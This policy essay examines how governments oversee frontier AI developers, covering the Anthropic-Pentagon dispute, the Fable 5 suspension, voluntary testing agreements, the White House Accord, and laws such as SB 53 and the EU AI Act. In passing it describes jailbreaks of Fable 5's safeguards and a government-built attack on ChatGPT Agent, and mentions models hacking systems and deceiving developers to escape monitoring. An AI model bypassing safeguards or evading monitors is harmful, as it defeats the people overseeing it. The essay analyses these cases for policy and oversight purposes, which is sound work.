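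All this is a good reason to buy from another vendor. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Department off Claude. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government has a partial answer. Contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military, so the Department needs some control over what its suppliers use if it wants to stop using Claude. That supports keeping Claude out of military work, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop a contractor from using it in, say, its payroll office.

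The main argument against punishment is its effect on other companies. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. AI developers have particular reason to worry, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. A developer considering a new limit now knows that it may lose federal business to a rival as a result. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time the Department cut Anthropic off. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Managers who remember that figure will probably be harder to persuade when their safety staff propose a restriction.

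Punishment may also encourage concealment. Anthropic had stated its limits in terms the Department could understand and explained them at length. In his memo, Michael held it against the company that its leadership had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic had no objection. Other developers may conclude that they should write vaguer policies and ask fewer questions.

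There is little evidence so far that government pressure has led developers to drop their safety limits. Anthropic kept its two limits, but it could afford to, with a private valuation that Fortune (2026) put at roughly $1 trillion in July. A smaller developer might have given way. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so at least some people at rival companies took the threat seriously.

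### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. A small group of partners got Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic switched both off three days later.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The government did not publish the order, but an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and public access returned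 on 1 July. Axios was referring to this directive when it wrote in July of "export controls on Anthropic".

Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreigners. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the directive's legal authority was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such "is-informed" letters to companies that sell chips to China. Those letters usually concern particular buyers, but this order covered every foreigner.

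Anthropic gave its account of the reason in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code. Anthropic also said that its classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, as a safety margin, and that Amazon's method had not gone beyond that margin.

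The government has not published its account. Officials may have had intelligence they could not share, and three days after the launch of a powerful model they had little time to find out whether the bypass was a sign of a worse problem. A company is also a poor judge of how serious the flaws in its own safeguards are. But American officials had helped test the safeguards before launch, and no developer can yet make a model that is impossible to jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, developers could release almost nothing. One source told Axios that an agreed way of grading jailbreaks might have prevented the controls.

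Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. European law already lets the European Commission restrict a model's access to the market. A supervisor could also have the authority to delay a release.

### What the overrides did to information, help, restraint and accountability

This section has only one case of each kind of override, and both cases involve the same company, government and year. They may not be independent, since Just Security notes speculation that the Commerce Department singled out Anthropic because of its earlier fight with the Pentagon. Other governments should therefore take the effects below seriously as possibilities, but should not assume they will recur.

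The military dispute probably made information harder to get, at least for the Department. In January Amodei was still sending Michael detailed explanations of how Claude behaves and where it fails, and a company that expects to be blacklisted has less reason to be open. But the dispute did not affect the whole government this way. In April Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

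After the Fable suspension, Anthropic promised the government more information than before, including earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and threat reports before publication. The directive may have helped secure these commitments, but Anthropic had been working with officials on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and a presidential order of 2 June had already set out a voluntary route for early access.

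The effect on technical help was also mixed. The Pentagon gave up a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite", along with the help of the people who built it. In the Fable case, Anthropic offered government testers computing power for their research and staff to work beside them. But the directive also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. If any of them worked on the safeguards, it locked them out of the model while their colleagues were trying to fix it.

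The Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic's two limits and failed. It can still get models without them from suppliers that accept all lawful uses, so the limits now protect fewer people than they did. The Fable directive did produce restraint. Anthropic withheld the model from the public for 18 days and trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Nobody outside the government can tell whether this prevented an attack.

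Other developers noticed the shutdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose company had just negotiated with the government over GPT-5.6, said on CNBC in July that companies need to be confident in their safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". Companies may agree more quickly to a government's voluntary requests if it has recently shut down another company's model.

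Neither override improved accountability much. Anthropic had to obey the Fable directive, but the letter contained no specific reasons, and the public could not judge whether the company had been careless or the officials too hasty. The military dispute produced far more explanation, though mostly from the government, which had to justify its designation in court because Anthropic had the money and the will to sue.

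## What can voluntary agreements and contracts with safety teams achieve?

By the time the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5, American and British officials had been testing AI developers' models for about two years under voluntary agreements. A developer that signs one lets a government institute examine a model, and the developer's safety staff work with the officials. The institute tells the developer what it finds.

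Such agreements count as contracting even when neither side pays. Paid contracts give a government more leverage but also create more to dispute, as Anthropic's contract with the Department of War showed.

Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, started under the same name. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* noted that its main role seemed largely unchanged. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

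### How a testing agreement works

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that both companies committed to sharing models before and after release, but that the full agreement is not public. CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Outsiders have to piece together the procedure from announcements and what the companies choose to describe.

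Voluntary agreements and contracts first give testers access to a model, at a minimum the same access a customer has. That is not enough to measure what the model can do, because a model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to. Developers therefore sometimes supply a version not trained to refuse. OpenAI gave the British institute such versions in 2025, along with unreleased safeguards and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations.

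Testing before release is hard to time. The developer may change a model after giving it to testers, which makes early results out of date, but testing later can leave no time to fix the problems found. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico in April 2024 that testing before release was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". Haven adds that a developer can hand over a model and wait for a report, which hardly disrupts its schedule, or talk to the testers throughout, which takes more of everyone's time but produces a more thorough assessment.

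Confidentiality terms protect the developer's trade secrets and keep dangerous findings away from people who would misuse them. The institute reports its findings to the developer, whose staff decide what to fix, and the testers may then test again. Other officials can see some of the results. In the summer of 2024, for example, the British institute shared test results with the American one. The public learns only what the developer includes in its system card or an institute decides to publish.

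The developer can also disagree with the findings. Haven found that the American announcement set no consequences for ignoring test results and did not define which findings would require action. Neither institute can block a release, so a developer that thinks the testers are wrong can launch the model anyway. The testers can only try to persuade it or warn other parts of government. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group is in much the same position.

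### What joint testing has produced

OpenAI described its work with both institutes in September 2025. CAISI's testers had examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and software on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. They built an attack that worked about half the time by combining these flaws with a way of misleading the model. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

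The British testers looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. They sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by retraining its classifiers.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and a count of repaired flaws does not measure how many remain. But a company gains little by inventing flaws that its own staff missed, so the central claim that government testers found real problems is credible. The collaboration had also deepened. In 2024, according to Haven, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given the British institute early access to models, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had. A year later, OpenAI was sharing unreleased safeguards.

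Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons stockpile, shows more clearly what an agreement can add. Anthropic wanted a classifier that could tell a physics student's question from a bomb-maker's. Its staff could not know exactly which details mattered, because much of that knowledge is secret. The NNSA's experts had the knowledge but could not go through Claude users' private conversations. So the experts drew up a list of warning signs they were allowed to share, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, which it tested on artificial conversations.

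In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier separated worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary testing. The company was already using it on real traffic and said the early results were good. Real traffic is harder than the test because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics is harmless. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million innocent conversations, reviewers would have 10,000 false alarms to read.

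Still, it seems unlikely that either side could have built the classifier alone. A law could require every developer to have one, but developers would still need someone with the right clearance to explain what it should detect.

Tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very hard to learn much from test results about settings that weren't tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to several agents working together.

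In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gives the example of a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight and so misses a serious mistake it made along the way. The Fable 5 bypass also shows that testing can miss problems, since American officials had helped test the safeguards that failed.

### The confidential American process

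The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up another way for developers to share models with the government. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under the order:

- Officials develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
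- A developer can ask for that decision while it is still working on a model.
- If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Conditions cover secrecy, security, intellectual property and how officials may use what they receive.
- The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

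The 30 days end when partners get the model, so officials may see it well before the public does. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 later that month followed a similar pattern. The order covers only cyber capability, so the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra would not bring a model under it, although CAISSI might examine such faults under its separate agreements.

The order also says that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued a directive restricting Fable 5 anyway. A developer that shares a model voluntarily therefore has no guarantee that the government will keep the arrangement voluntary. The Commerce Department is also CAISSI's parent department, so a developer's lawyers have an obvious reason to worry about what its safety staff tell the centre. Strict limits on how officials may use the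 information would help, but outsiders cannot see the limits the two sides agreed.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Reports differ on how much the companies knew. According to Constantin, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans who said that those three companies and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. Both accounts could be true if the draft was vague or officials later changed it.

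More than a month later, the framework was still unpublished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the process had been "productive", but outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers found anything or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result.

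There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A published cyber test could show foreign governments which attacks American officials fear most, and developers could train their models to score well on it. But they hardly apply to the rules on who may submit a model, how long the review takes and what happens afterwards. Semafor points out that a company left out of the briefing would struggle to decide whether to join. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has urged the White House to publish the framework.

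### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the president's preferred term for AI. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its text.

It opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and in a way that earns trust. The companies then commit to four layers of controls and audits.

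**Internal controls.** Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. The text lists cyber, biological and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which seems to be a response to the Hugging Face break-in. Because the commitment covers training, it applies even to models that never reach customers, but the text sets no threshold at which a company must stop.

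Each company will "empower" an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that any problems are fixed. This is close to internal audit, but the clause doesn't protect the team's members from dismissal or guarantee them a budget.

Under the Accord, **each company will work with an independent auditor or evaluator**, which the company chooses. This could be an evaluator embedded in the company with access close to an employee's. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could pass very different tests.

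An independent committee of each company's board will receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and will make sure the company deals with the problems they find. OpenAI already has a board safety committee. Reporting directly to the board would help if managers were inclined to soften bad news, though the text does not explicitly give the committee power to stop a release.

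The companies also agree to meet regularly to develop standards. They accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later, and they promise to keep to them either way.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it is not legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of checking compliance. The government provided a signature and a ceremony but made no commitments of its own, including any to read the auditors' reports.

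Voluntary commitments may be indirectly enforceable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the Accord as largely a positive step towards self-regulation and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to act against a company that breaks its public promises. This would work best for promises that are easy to check. For example, an official could show that a company had never appointed an outside auditor, but would find it much harder to show that its controls were not "robust".

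Britain planned to back its voluntary code for private military companies with government contracts. The American government buys a great deal of AI and could use its contracts to back the four layers. It would need to apply the terms evenly, because the Anthropic dispute gave companies reason to suspect that officials might use a contract to punish one of them.

For now, the Accord may be most useful inside the companies. A safety manager who wants money for an audit team can point out that the chief executive signed the Accord alongside the president. That gives the request some weight, but probably less each year if nobody outside the company asks about the Accord.

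### Can the government keep its side of the bargain?

An agreement to test models is of little use if the government cannot test them well. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Haven wrote in 2024 that leading AI researchers in the private sector could earn nearly $1 million. At that salary, CAISSI's whole budget would pay for about ten of them and leave nothing for computers. Government scientists accept much less, but the centre then has to recruit people willing to give up most of what they could earn.

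CAISSI also lacks a permanent head. Officials hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in since. This turnover matters especially for voluntary work, because developers share sensitive material partly out of personal trust, which each new director has to earn.

The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Publication is one of the few ways a tester with no legal powers can influence a company. Customers and reporters will question a developer that ignores a public report, but it may never have to explain itself if the report is confidential.

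Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and the centre would then find more problems but tell fewer people about them. An informal arrangement makes political interference harder to detect, since it may leave no record of who asked for a change.

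Hatheway doubts that the centre was independent even before this. She notes that it calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and that its evaluations, however rigorous, depend on the cooperation of the companies it examines. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, probably partly because it prefers a friendly tester to a regulator and partly because the testing is useful to it. The company had two serious flaws found at public expense, and customers are more likely to believe a safety claim if a competent outsider has checked it.

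Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asks what government testers are for if companies are setting up their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. The nuclear classifier suggests that government testers are useful for tests that draw on secret information. Private evaluators can look for ordinary software flaws as well as civil servants can, but they have no access to weapons secrets or intelligence about foreign hackers unless the government shares them. A centre with $10 million would do well to spend it on tests that benefit from that information.

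### What if a developer says no?

A developer can end a voluntary agreement, delay access until it is no longer useful, or fail to act on the resulting report. Hatheway argues that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that public safety should not depend on which chief executive is in charge.

Supporters reply that agreements start quickly and teach both sides how to do the work. The American institute signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it was less than a year old, and officials designed the 2026 framework in two months. But agreements are fast only when both parties already want one.

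The claim about skills has better support. CAISI's testers learned how a commercial agent works from the inside, OpenAI's engineers learned how a skilled attacker would approach it, and Anthropic now has a nuclear classifier that it could not have designed from public information. Haven thought that early practice would also prepare the American institute to test models properly once the industry settled on standards. That benefit lasts only if the people with these skills stay, and CAISI has been losing staff.

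The agreements have lasted better than their legal status would suggest. Those with OpenAI and Anthropic have survived a change of president and official moves away from the word "safety", and the centre has added three more companies. A company that withdrew now would attract suspicion at a bad time. Since the Fable 5 shutdown, refusing to cooperate is also risky, even though no rule forbids it, which makes the agreements more effective but somewhat less voluntary.

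The two sides have published results only on problems that the developer wanted to solve anyway. OpenAI does not want criminals to take over its customers' sessions, and Anthropic does not want to help anyone build a bomb. The published results do not include a harder case, in which a finding would cost a developer months of sales and its own staff dispute the evidence, so they give little reason to expect that a developer would act on the finding in such a case.

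Better terms could help without a new law. A developer could agree to give notice before it withdraws access, to answer every serious finding in writing, and to let the institute say publicly whether it tested a model and whether the two sides disagreed. The developer could still overrule the testers and release the model, but no longer in private. A company that expects to act on the findings would give up little by agreeing, so a refusal would suggest that it may not expect to act on them.

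Voluntary agreements bind only the companies that sign them. Developers that cut corners on safety have the least reason to invite in a competent tester, because they have the most to lose from one. Careful companies then take on the expense and delay of testing while careless rivals avoid both, and only a rule that applies to all of them can change that.

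## Can the law make a developer regulate itself?

A legislature can bind every developer at once, but it has to know what to require. Officials who don't know how to contain a highly capable model cannot write a good rule for doing so, and a rule copied from today's best practice may soon be out of date. A law passed in 2025 might well have required sandboxes, and a year later OpenAI decided that sandboxes were not enough on their own.

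A government can order each company to write its own safety rules and then hold the company to them. Governments tried versions of this with coal mines, meat plants and chemical works long before anyone proposed it for AI.

### Rules the company writes and the state enforces

*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) set out the strictest version of legally required self-regulation. Braithwaite, a criminologist whose research on corporate crime had included interviews with more than 200 senior executives, thought company inspectors were often better than government ones. At one Australian drug factory, the American parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for over a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

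But Braithwaite did not trust companies to act on what their inspectors found when doing so would cost money. His scheme therefore adds the state at several points:

1. Each company writes rules that fit its own circumstances.
2. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back for revision. Outside groups can comment, and the rules must meet minimum standards in legislation.
3. The company sets up an independent compliance group to inspect its operations.
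4. Government inspectors audit the compliance group and make occasional spot checks of their own.
5. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. If managers overrule the compliance group, its director must tell the regulator, and commits a crime by keeping quiet.

The last step would change the most at an AI developer. OpenAI's leadership can set aside the advice of its Safety Advisory Group without telling anyone outside the company. Under Braithwaite's scheme, leadership could still set the advice aside, but a regulator would hear that it had. He also suggests requiring companies to report and explain the dismissal of a compliance director. If a similar duty had covered whole teams, officials would have learned whether OpenAI had really disbanded its Preparedness Team.

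Many of Braithwaite's readers doubted that a company's own employees could be independent. He answered with examples from the drug industry, where he had seen compliance staff win arguments against managers who put profit first. At some American companies, the head of quality control signed a decision on every batch of a drug, and only the president could overrule it, which had to be done in writing. Presidents had little reason to try, because no single batch was worth the risk of having signed off on a drug that injured customers.

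That reasoning applies poorly to frontier AI. A new model can be most of what a developer sells for several months, so a chief executive has far more to gain by overruling the safety staff. The law would have to rely more on the duty to tell a regulator.

Braithwaite expected approval to take less work than it might seem. American coal mines already wrote their own plans for roof supports and dust control, and officials told him that most approvals took a couple of working days, although an innovative plan could take thirty. A regulator of frontier AI would have only a few plans to read, but nearly all of them would be innovative, so each could take longer to approve.

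He was less confident about preventing evasion. A company's lawyers will spend longer on its rules than any official can, and he conceded that he had no satisfactory answer to this. He argued in partial defence that companies already exploit complicated general laws, and that short rules written for one company would probably be no easier to evade.

### When does it make sense to regulate planning?

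Enforced self-regulation is a form of management-based regulation, in which the law requires a firm to plan for and manage its risks without prescribing the technical means. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares this approach with technical standards, which specify the equipment or method a firm must use, and with outcome targets, which set the result it must achieve.

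American meat and poultry plants have worked under a rule of this kind since the late 1990s. A plant draws a flow chart of its production line and lists what could contaminate the food at each stage. It picks the points where it can control a hazard, sets a limit for each, and decides how often to check. When a reading is outside the limit, staff must correct the cause and keep the affected food off the market. Nobody in government approves the plan in advance. Inspectors can read the plan and the plant's records, and the plant breaks the law if its plan is inadequate or it ships contaminated food.

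Other versions are stricter or more lenient. Canada approves fish processors' plans before they take effect. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the firm doesn't have to carry it out.

Coglianese and Lazer expect the choice between these kinds of rule to depend on what officials can easily find out. If they can measure the harm, they should set a target and let firms decide how to meet it. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, officials can identify a good method and require everyone to use it. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when officials can neither measure the harm nor identify a good method for everyone.

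Frontier AI meets the measurement condition fairly well. The harm that matters most is a catastrophe, which nobody can usefully count after the fact. Chemical accidents posed the same difficulty. Tests before release measure only what a model might do and can be inconclusive, as OpenAI's were for Astra.

It is less clear whether AI developers meet the condition that firms vary. Developers are few and build similar products, so they differ less than a juice factory and a slaughterhouse do. But Coglianese and Lazer also count change over time as variation, and few industries change their technology as quickly as this one.

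Some parts of the problem are simple enough for ordinary rules. For example, a legislature could require particular locks on the computers that store a trained model. It could also add outcome targets to a law that requires companies to make plans, as the Department of Agriculture did when it set limits for *Salmonella* alongside its rule on plans. For AI, the target might be a maximum success rate for a standard set of jailbreaks, once companies and officials had agreed on how to grade them.

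Coglianese and Lazer also make a more troublesome assumption, that a firm can generally work out how to prevent harm more easily than the government can. A meat plant can draw on a century of microbiology to do this. An AI developer's staff know their model better than any official does, but they may not know how to make it safe, so a developer could write an honest plan, follow it, and still fail to prevent harm.

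### Planning, carrying out the plan, or both?

A law can require a firm to plan, to carry out its plan, or both. Coglianese and Lazer use the firm's incentives to work out which is needed. *C* is the cost of planning, and *M* is the firm's gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the plan loses money. The firm doesn't know *M* until it has planned, so it starts with an expected value, *E(M)*.

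- If *E(M)* is greater than *C* and *M* turns out positive, the firm will plan and act without any law.
- If *E(M)* is less than *C* but *M* would turn out positive, the law only has to make the firm plan. The Massachusetts law rests on this hope.
- If *E(M)* is greater than *C* but *M* turns out negative, the firm will plan willingly and then needs a push to act.
- If *E(M)* is less than *C* and *M* is negative, the law has to enforce both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is the most common case.

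OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra probably had a positive *M*, because the model's faults also made it a worse product. If a model were popular and only the capability testers worried about it, *M* would be negative, and a duty to plan would achieve little by itself.

However, forcing firms to act on their findings can discourage them from looking for problems. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm that sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Before the cost of planning, that makes planning worth $100,000 to the firm. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a hazard that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not plan. A developer could reason the same way about a test for dangerous capabilities. A law that makes developers respond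 to test results therefore also has to specify some of the tests, or at least let officials see which ones a developer chose not to run.

### What California, New York and the European Union require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A company can demonstrate compliance by following a Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

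| | California: SB 53 | European Union: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Written framework** | The developer publishes one, follows it and reviews it every year | A signatory writes one, follows it and gives it to the Commission's AI Office |
| **Responsibility** | The framework describes the company's internal governance | A signatory assigns oversight, management and checking of risks within the company |
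| **Resources** | No specific duty | A signatory gives those responsible suitable staff, money, computing power and information |
| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Internal use** | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments go to the state, normally every three months | Model reports describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it |
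| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

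None of these laws adopts all of Braithwaite's scheme. SB 53 adopts his central idea by making it unlawful for a large developer to break its own published framework, and it protects employees who report catastrophic risks. But no official approves the framework first, so a developer with a weak framework can comply by doing the little it promised, as long as the framework covers the topics the statute lists. The EU comes closer, because the AI Office receives the framework and the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or recall it.

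The penalties also differ in scale. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, but it could face an EU fine of $1.2 billion. California's penalty would matter mainly because of the publicity from a lawsuit, which only the state's attorney general can bring.

Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. They suggest asking how long the models run without a person steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested if a model can consistently fool its monitors. Without questions like these, a developer could satisfy the duty with a few reassuring paragraphs every quarter.

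SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It includes, for example, deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether OpenAI would have had to report it probably depends on how a lawyer reads the deception provision. An incident of that size should clearly be reportable.

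An early dispute in California concerned the wording of a framework. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI was therefore interpreting a rule it had written itself. A regulator that had approved the framework might have noticed the ambiguity before the dispute, and would at least have had its own view of what the rule meant.

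### When Anthropic rewrote its own rules

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out future safety work, and on Risk Reports.

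A respectable argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous models from less careful companies. But outsiders would most want the promise to hold when competition makes a pause difficult. Anyone who had relied on the promise, such as an official who thought a law unnecessary because Anthropic had already committed itself, lost that protection when the company changed the document.

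SB 53 was already in force, but it would not have prevented the rewrite. The law lets a developer materially change its framework without permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic had also published a separate SB 53 compliance framework in December 2025 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go further than the law. So the more ambitious promises were in the document that the state was less able to enforce.

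Other developers have good reason to do the same. If a company can be fined for breaking a promise but not for failing to make one, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Under Braithwaite's scheme, a regulator must approve a company's rules, so it could refuse to let the company weaken them. The regulator could also ask every developer to accept the same condition for a pause, so that no company would have to stop alone. To do that, it would need its own view of when a pause is necessary.

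### Who inside the company checks?

The Code of Practice calls for signatories to decide who will assure the board, or an equivalent body, that the company is managing its most serious risks adequately, but it doesn't specify how they should do this. Gomez and colleagues wrote their proposal for internal audit in December 2025 partly to fill that gap. Unlike Braithwaite's compliance group, an internal auditor checks the controls themselves, including whether the compliance staff are doing their job.

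They divide the auditor's scope into three levels. Model audits check whether dangerous-capability tests reflect how the model really behaves and whether its classifiers work. Audits of the surrounding systems cover areas such as the security of the trained model, access to unreleased versions, and monitoring. Governance audits examine who can approve a release, who can override a safety decision, and whether warnings reach the board.

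Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but Gomez and colleagues rate them as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, because new jailbreaks and new models keep appearing. They expect governance audits to cost less and stay valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues had no working audit function at a developer to measure, so these ratings are judgements, but they seem plausible. For example, an auditor could check minutes and emails, without testing the model, to find out whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the final test results before a launch.

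A chief audit executive would propose a plan based on the company's greatest risks, and the board would approve it. This reporting line would give the board a source of information that the chief executive doesn't control. Caputo found that OpenAI's board lacked such a source in 2024. The reporting line would help less at a company whose founder dominates the board.

The auditors could be employees, an outside firm, or both. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two under an internal chief. Employees can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, and outsiders are more likely to be independent. Both groups would have to recruit from the same few specialists. Auditors who can read code and logs produce better audits, but their access also creates another way for secrets to leak. The proposed remedies are to give auditors different levels of access, limit how long it lasts,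 or have them work in a closed environment.

The speed of model releases may be the hardest problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, so three newer models might be out before the findings of a yearly audit were ready. They suggest auditing different controls at different intervals, with quick reviews when something changes. That would suit a developer's release process, but it would interrupt the safety staff more often, and they would spend some of their testing time answering auditors' questions.

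### Do these laws produce safety or paperwork?

In 2003, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec used the phrase "cosmetic compliance" for internal compliance systems that make a company look responsible, and may reduce its legal liability, but do little to prevent misconduct. A developer with such a system could easily publish a framework, appoint a head of safety and file its quarterly summaries, and still release the same models on the same dates as it would have without the system.

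Evidence from the American meat industry partly supports the charge. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations of the planning rule in 44 of them. Of those 44 plants, 42 had not fully analysed their hazards. The government already had inspectors in every plant, but Coglianese and Lazer report that the inspectors could judge only whether a plant followed its plan and lacked the expertise to assess the plan itself. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought reviewing all the plans could take them up to five more years.

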